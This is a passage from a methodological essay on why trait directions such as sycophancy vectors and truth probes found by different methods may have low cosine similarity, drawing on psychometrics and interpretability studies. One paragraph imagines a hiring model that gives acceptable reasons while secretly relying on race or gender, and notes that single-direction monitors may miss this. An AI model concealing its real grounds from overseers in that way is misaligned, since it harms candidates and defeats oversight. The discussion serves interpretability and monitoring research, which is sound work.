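If repeated estimates have a cosine of 0.3 with each other for one method and 0.5 for the other, two methods that estimate the same direction should have a cosine of about √(0.3 × 0.5), or 0.39, with each other. An observed cosine of 0.2 would then correspond to about 0.2 / √0.15, or 0.52, without noise. Psychologists call this division the correction for attenuation.

Noise does not explain every low figure. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, discuss a study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy by their classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. The reliabilities were 0.82 and 0.28, so the two measures should have correlated at about 0.48 if they measured the same thing, but they correlated at only 0.13.

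The correction assumes the errors are independent. If both methods use the same examples, they share some sampling error and can agree at more than 0.39. The correction is also of little use when the estimates are very unreliable. For the Yoruba text in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, the agreement figures are 0.21 and 0.12, so the highest cosine we should expect is 0.16. Chance alone gives about 0.1 in 100 effective dimensions, so we would learn almost nothing from a low cosine there.

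The correction does not cover systematic errors, such as a nuisance feature that enters a mean difference every time.

### Agreement between methods and differences between traits

Campbell and Fiske required both convergent validity, which means that different methods of measuring one trait agree, and discriminant validity, which means that measures of different traits stay distinct. They required the second because every test score reflects both the trait and the method.

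One of their examples is a 1937 study of rats. Hunger and thirst, both measured with an activity wheel, correlated at 0.87, about as highly as each measure correlated with itself on a repeat test. Hunger measured with the wheel and hunger measured with an obstruction box correlated at only 0.48. This suggests that the wheel scores largely reflected how rats behave in wheels, rather than hunger or thirst specifically.

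For directions, this suggests comparing a cosine of 0.2 with other cosines rather than with 1. Suppose the mean difference and the probe for sycophancy have a cosine of 0.2. If the same mean difference has a cosine of 0.02 with probes for formality and other traits, the two methods have found something specific to sycophancy. If those cosines are also 0.2, there is no evidence that they have. A stricter test is whether the cosine between the two sycophancy directions is higher than the cosines between mean differences for different traits.

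A high cosine needs the same check, because it can come from a nuisance feature in the data. For example, the directions u + 2n and v + 2n share the nuisance feature n. If u, v and n are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the two directions is 4/5, or 0.8, even though u and v, the parts meant to represent the trait, have nothing in common.

Wimsatt (1981) calls the general error "illusory robustness" in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*. A result is robust in Wimsatt's sense if several independent methods lead to it. For example, we take a table to be real because we see and feel its edges in the same place. If three independent methods each have a one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. But if a single flaw in the data misleads all three, the chance remains one in ten.

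According to Wimsatt, methods that disagree may be measuring different things, or measuring one thing with different biases. In the second case, we can learn about the instruments from the disagreement. This applies well to mean differences and discriminants, because we can use the covariance of the activations to predict how the two should differ. If the observed difference matches the prediction, it is no evidence against the trait.

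Campbell and Fiske add that the trait may not be "a functional unity", which would count against it. They cite a study of attitudes towards authority. In interviews, attitudes towards fathers and bosses correlated at 0.64, which on its own might have suggested a general attitude towards authority. But the correlation between the interviews and a checklist was 0.40 for attitudes towards fathers and −0.10 for attitudes towards bosses. Campbell and Fiske found no evidence of a general attitude, though the attitude towards fathers had some support.

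It can be hard to tell these cases apart. In a later note on personality research, Wimsatt wondered whether researchers in the studies that Campbell and Fiske reviewed had trouble separating the phenomenon from their tools of analysis, and recalled that Fiske agreed. The same problem arises with persona vectors because the instructions that elicit sycophancy also define it. Two sets of instructions might therefore measure one trait in two ways or measure two different traits.

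### Three ways to interpret disagreement

Some researchers take disagreement between methods as a sign that the trait's name refers to several things, or to nothing. The physicist Percy Bridgman held an extreme version of this view in 1927, arguing that each way of measuring something defines its own concept. Sycophancy measured by a mean difference and sycophancy measured by a probe would then be two concepts. Campbell and Fiske rejected Bridgman's view because researchers who use only one method can't separate the trait from the method.

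*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) makes a more moderate case about truth. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes, which are small neural networks, to classify statements as true or false from LLaMA-30B's activations, leaving one topic out of the training data each time. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts they hadn't been trained on, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

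Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably found a feature that only correlated with truth in the training data. Any method trained on the same affirmative statements could have found the same feature, so this is also an example of a shared confound. Their conclusion is only about the probes, and they leave open whether language models track truth in some other way.

In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for calling an internal representation a belief. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. It should be accurate on questions whose answers the model ought to know. It should be coherent, so that negating or rephrasing a statement has the right effect. It should be uniform, so that the same way of reading it works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.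 And the model should use it when producing its output.

A low cosine matters for the uniformity requirement. A direction that represents truth for cities but points the opposite way for numbers would not be uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track truth piecemeal and so have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation of belief. They also describe uniformity as a practical requirement that depends on the tools available. If researchers had a theory of where to look for each kind of statement, a method that followed it could be uniform even though the directions differed.

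*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* is closer to a second interpretation, in which low cosine counts only against the idea that a trait is a single direction. It argues that dissimilar probes do not show that a model lacks a general truth direction, because the search may have missed one. It also argues that similar probes do not rule out directions specific to one kind of truth.

Wimsatt gives an example of how a search can miss something real. To sharpen television pictures of Mars, scientists combined many images so that random noise would average out. The moon Deimos averaged out as well, because it was never in the same place twice. The scientists knew Deimos was there, so they could adjust the program to find it. A mean difference can similarly miss a concept if the concept's direction changes with the context. In an extreme case, the seven steps from one weekday to the next add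 up to zero, so their mean is zero.

A drawback of treating a trait as a subspace is that larger subspaces are easier to find. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, a researcher can usually fit some subspace to any set of labels. The claim that a trait occupies a subspace is informative only if the researcher states how many dimensions the subspace has and tests it on new examples.

A third interpretation treats trait terms as useful summaries of behaviour that need not match any single thing inside the model. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a general version of this view in his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*. For Dennett, a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing all of it, even if the description gets some details wrong. If calling a model sycophantic predicts its answers to many new prompts, the trait is a real pattern in its behaviour,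 however many directions contribute to it.

Levinstein and Herrmann adapt an image from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine that fits this view. They compare models trained on the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with different twigs and branches inside. Herrmann and Levinstein also point out that many theories of belief need no internal representation. Decision theorists, for instance, infer a person's beliefs from that person's choices. But Herrmann and Levinstein argued in 2024 that language models produce too little behaviour for this, while researchers can inspect a model's activations completely. The claim about behaviour is weaker for models that can run code and search the web, like the one Yap tested.

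The second half still matters for safety. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and gives acceptable reasons for its recommendations while actually relying on race or gender. A summary of its visible behaviour might not reveal this, so an operator who wants to detect the trait needs to measure something inside the model. If the trait has different directions in different contexts, a monitor based on one of them will miss cases.

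The interpretations therefore suit different purposes. A trait can predict what a model will do even if it varies too much for one direction to detect it.

### What would count against a trait

Researchers can attribute a low cosine to the inner product, correlated features, noise, a cone of directions, or vectors with similar effects. An obvious objection is that if every possible cosine is compatible with the trait, the claim that the model has it seems unfalsifiable.

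Lee and colleagues raise a similar problem for the linear representation hypothesis. Its weak form, that models represent some features as directions, is hard to refute because a failure for one feature or one model doesn't rule out directions for other features or in other models. Researchers can also redefine the feature after a failure. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on the board game Othello that seemed not to represent the board linearly, because linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62% to 75% accurate. When the feature was redefined as "my piece" or "your piece", the probes were 99% accurate.

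Changing the definition was legitimate in the Othello case because the new definition led to a prediction that could have been wrong. The same standard can apply to explanations of a low cosine, since each one predicts something besides the cosine. Three kinds of result would be evidence against a single trait.

A failure to transfer between datasets is evidence against a shared encoding of a trait if it remains after correcting for covariance. Suppose that two reliable probes for sycophancy, trained on different datasets, have a covariance-weighted cosine near zero on both datasets. Neither a change of coordinates nor large weights on dimensions along which activations barely vary can explain that. If a probe trained on several datasets also fails on a held-out dataset, the case for a shared encoding is weak.

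Clearly separate effects on behaviour are also evidence against a single trait. Suppose one vector makes the model agree with users' opinions but not praise their work, and another does the reverse. If this holds on average over many prompts, at strengths that disrupt the model equally, the two vectors are not interchangeable ways of producing one trait. A lack of clear separation can undermine a distinction between traits, as with Yap's five vectors.

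A third test is to erase the direction for one kind of sycophancy and check whether the other kind is still readable. If it is fully readable, the two do not share a single direction. The amount of signal left matters, because a probe can succeed with very little. For example, if the mean differences for two kinds of sycophancy have a cosine of 0.98, removing the first leaves √(1 − 0.98²), or 20%, of the second. If the second was originally 10 standard deviations long, with equal noise in all directions, the remaining 2 standard deviations still give an AUROC of 0.92. Someone who looked only at the AUROC might conclude that the directions were separate, although they were almost the same.

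For truth, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports mixed transfer and erasure results. It also fits a model of overlapping subspaces to these results. The model assigns the most capacity to subspaces that three to six kinds of truth share, and less to directions that serve all of them or only one. This is evidence against both a single truth direction and a completely separate direction for each kind.

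Someone could accept failures on all three tests and still call the model sycophantic because of its behaviour, but behaviour can also count against that claim. Campbell and Fiske held that a trait should appear under more than one experimental condition and be distinguishable from other traits. If knowing that a model agrees with users' opinions did not help predict whether it would praise their work, "sycophancy" would be a poor summary of its behaviour.

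### Comparing how traits are arranged

Two methods can agree about how traits relate to one another even if the two directions they find for each trait are perpendicular. Suppose one method gives vectors for honesty, kindness and formality that use only the first three coordinates of a six-dimensional space, and another gives the same vectors moved to the last three. The two vectors for each trait then have a cosine of 0, but the cosine between any two traits is the same under both methods.

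This kind of match is called a second-order isomorphism. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman. They argued in 1970 that the mental representation of a square need not be square, but should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash.

Campbell and Fiske used the same idea as one of their criteria. In a study of 22 traits, people's ratings of themselves often agreed only moderately with their teammates' ratings of them. Self-rated assertiveness correlated more strongly with teammate-rated talkativeness (0.48) than self-ratings and teammate ratings of either trait did with each other (0.43 and 0.46). But the correlations among the traits were similar in both sets of ratings. Across all 231 pairs of traits, the two sets of correlations had a correlation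 of 0.84.

Cowley and colleagues found a comparable contrast in a small language model, Gemma-2-2B. They computed vectors for 18 words for states of water, such as "ice" and "steam", and for numerical temperatures. They took the differences within each group, such as from icy water to boiling water and from 1 °C to 100 °C. Matching differences had an average cosine of only 0.07. But the pattern of similarities among the differences in one group had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the pattern in the other, compared with an average of 0.31 when the researchers shuffled the labels. The shuffled average is well above zero because two differences that share an endpoint are similar regardless of the labels.

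*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, September 2026) compared a model with people, whereas the previous experiment compared two subjects within one model. The human data came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". For each pair of scales, the researchers calculated how strongly the ratings correlated across 2,000 characters.

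They then computed a direction for each scale in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They told the model to play a character known for one end of the scale, gave it a situation in which the two ends would lead to different behaviour, and recorded its activations as it answered. The direction was the average activation for one end minus the average for the other. Discarding scales with too few usable answers left 385 directions, or 73,920 pairs.

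Across those pairs, the similarity between two directions in the model correlated at 0.765 with the similarity between the two traits in human ratings. Removing pairs from clusters of near-synonyms lowered the correlation only to 0.708. Random halves of the volunteers gave patterns that correlated at 0.998, so noise in the human data does not explain why the correlation was below 1. The traits that fitted badly were mostly scales with little clear meaning for personality, such as "Coke" to "Pepsi".

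Geng and colleagues also tested the directions on quotations from 256 new characters. They compared the model's activations on the quotations with each direction, then compared the resulting profiles with the human ratings. The median correlation was 0.33 over all 385 scales, so the directions carry some information about personality beyond the prompts that produced them. The study did not test whether the directions affect the model's behaviour.

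The choice of characters could have inflated the main result. The model played the characters that people had rated highest or lowest on each scale. Scales with similar human ratings would often share characters, and the shared names could make those scales' directions similar. On the 220 scales where the comparison was possible, the correlation was 0.635 without any names, instead of 0.775. So the names may explain part of the match, but most of it remains without them.

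The match is also less detailed than you might expect from the number of traits. Two principal components, roughly intellectual competence and social warmth, accounted for 37% and 22% of the variation among the directions, and no other component reached 10%. Together, these two therefore account for more than 80% of the sum of squared dot products between the centred directions. A direction for "deceptive" that captured only coldness could therefore fit the overall pattern fairly well. A high correlation between arrangements is good evidence that a set of directions reflects how people think about personality, but much weaker evidence that any particular direction captures its trait.

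Researchers could use the same approach to compare two methods within one model, but they would need to choose the inner products carefully. If the discriminant for trait i is wᵢ = Σ⁻¹δᵢ, where δᵢ is its mean difference and every trait has the same covariance Σ, then

wᵢᵀΣwⱼ = δᵢᵀΣ⁻¹δⱼ

With Σ as the inner product for the discriminants and Σ⁻¹ for the mean differences, the two sets therefore have exactly the same arrangement, however low the ordinary cosine between each matching pair. Using ordinary cosine within both sets could make the arrangements look different only because the inner product is wrong. Since this equality holds for any set of mean differences, the two methods should use separate data. Removing the main axes of warmth and competence before the comparison would then test whether the methods agree on finer distinctions between traits.
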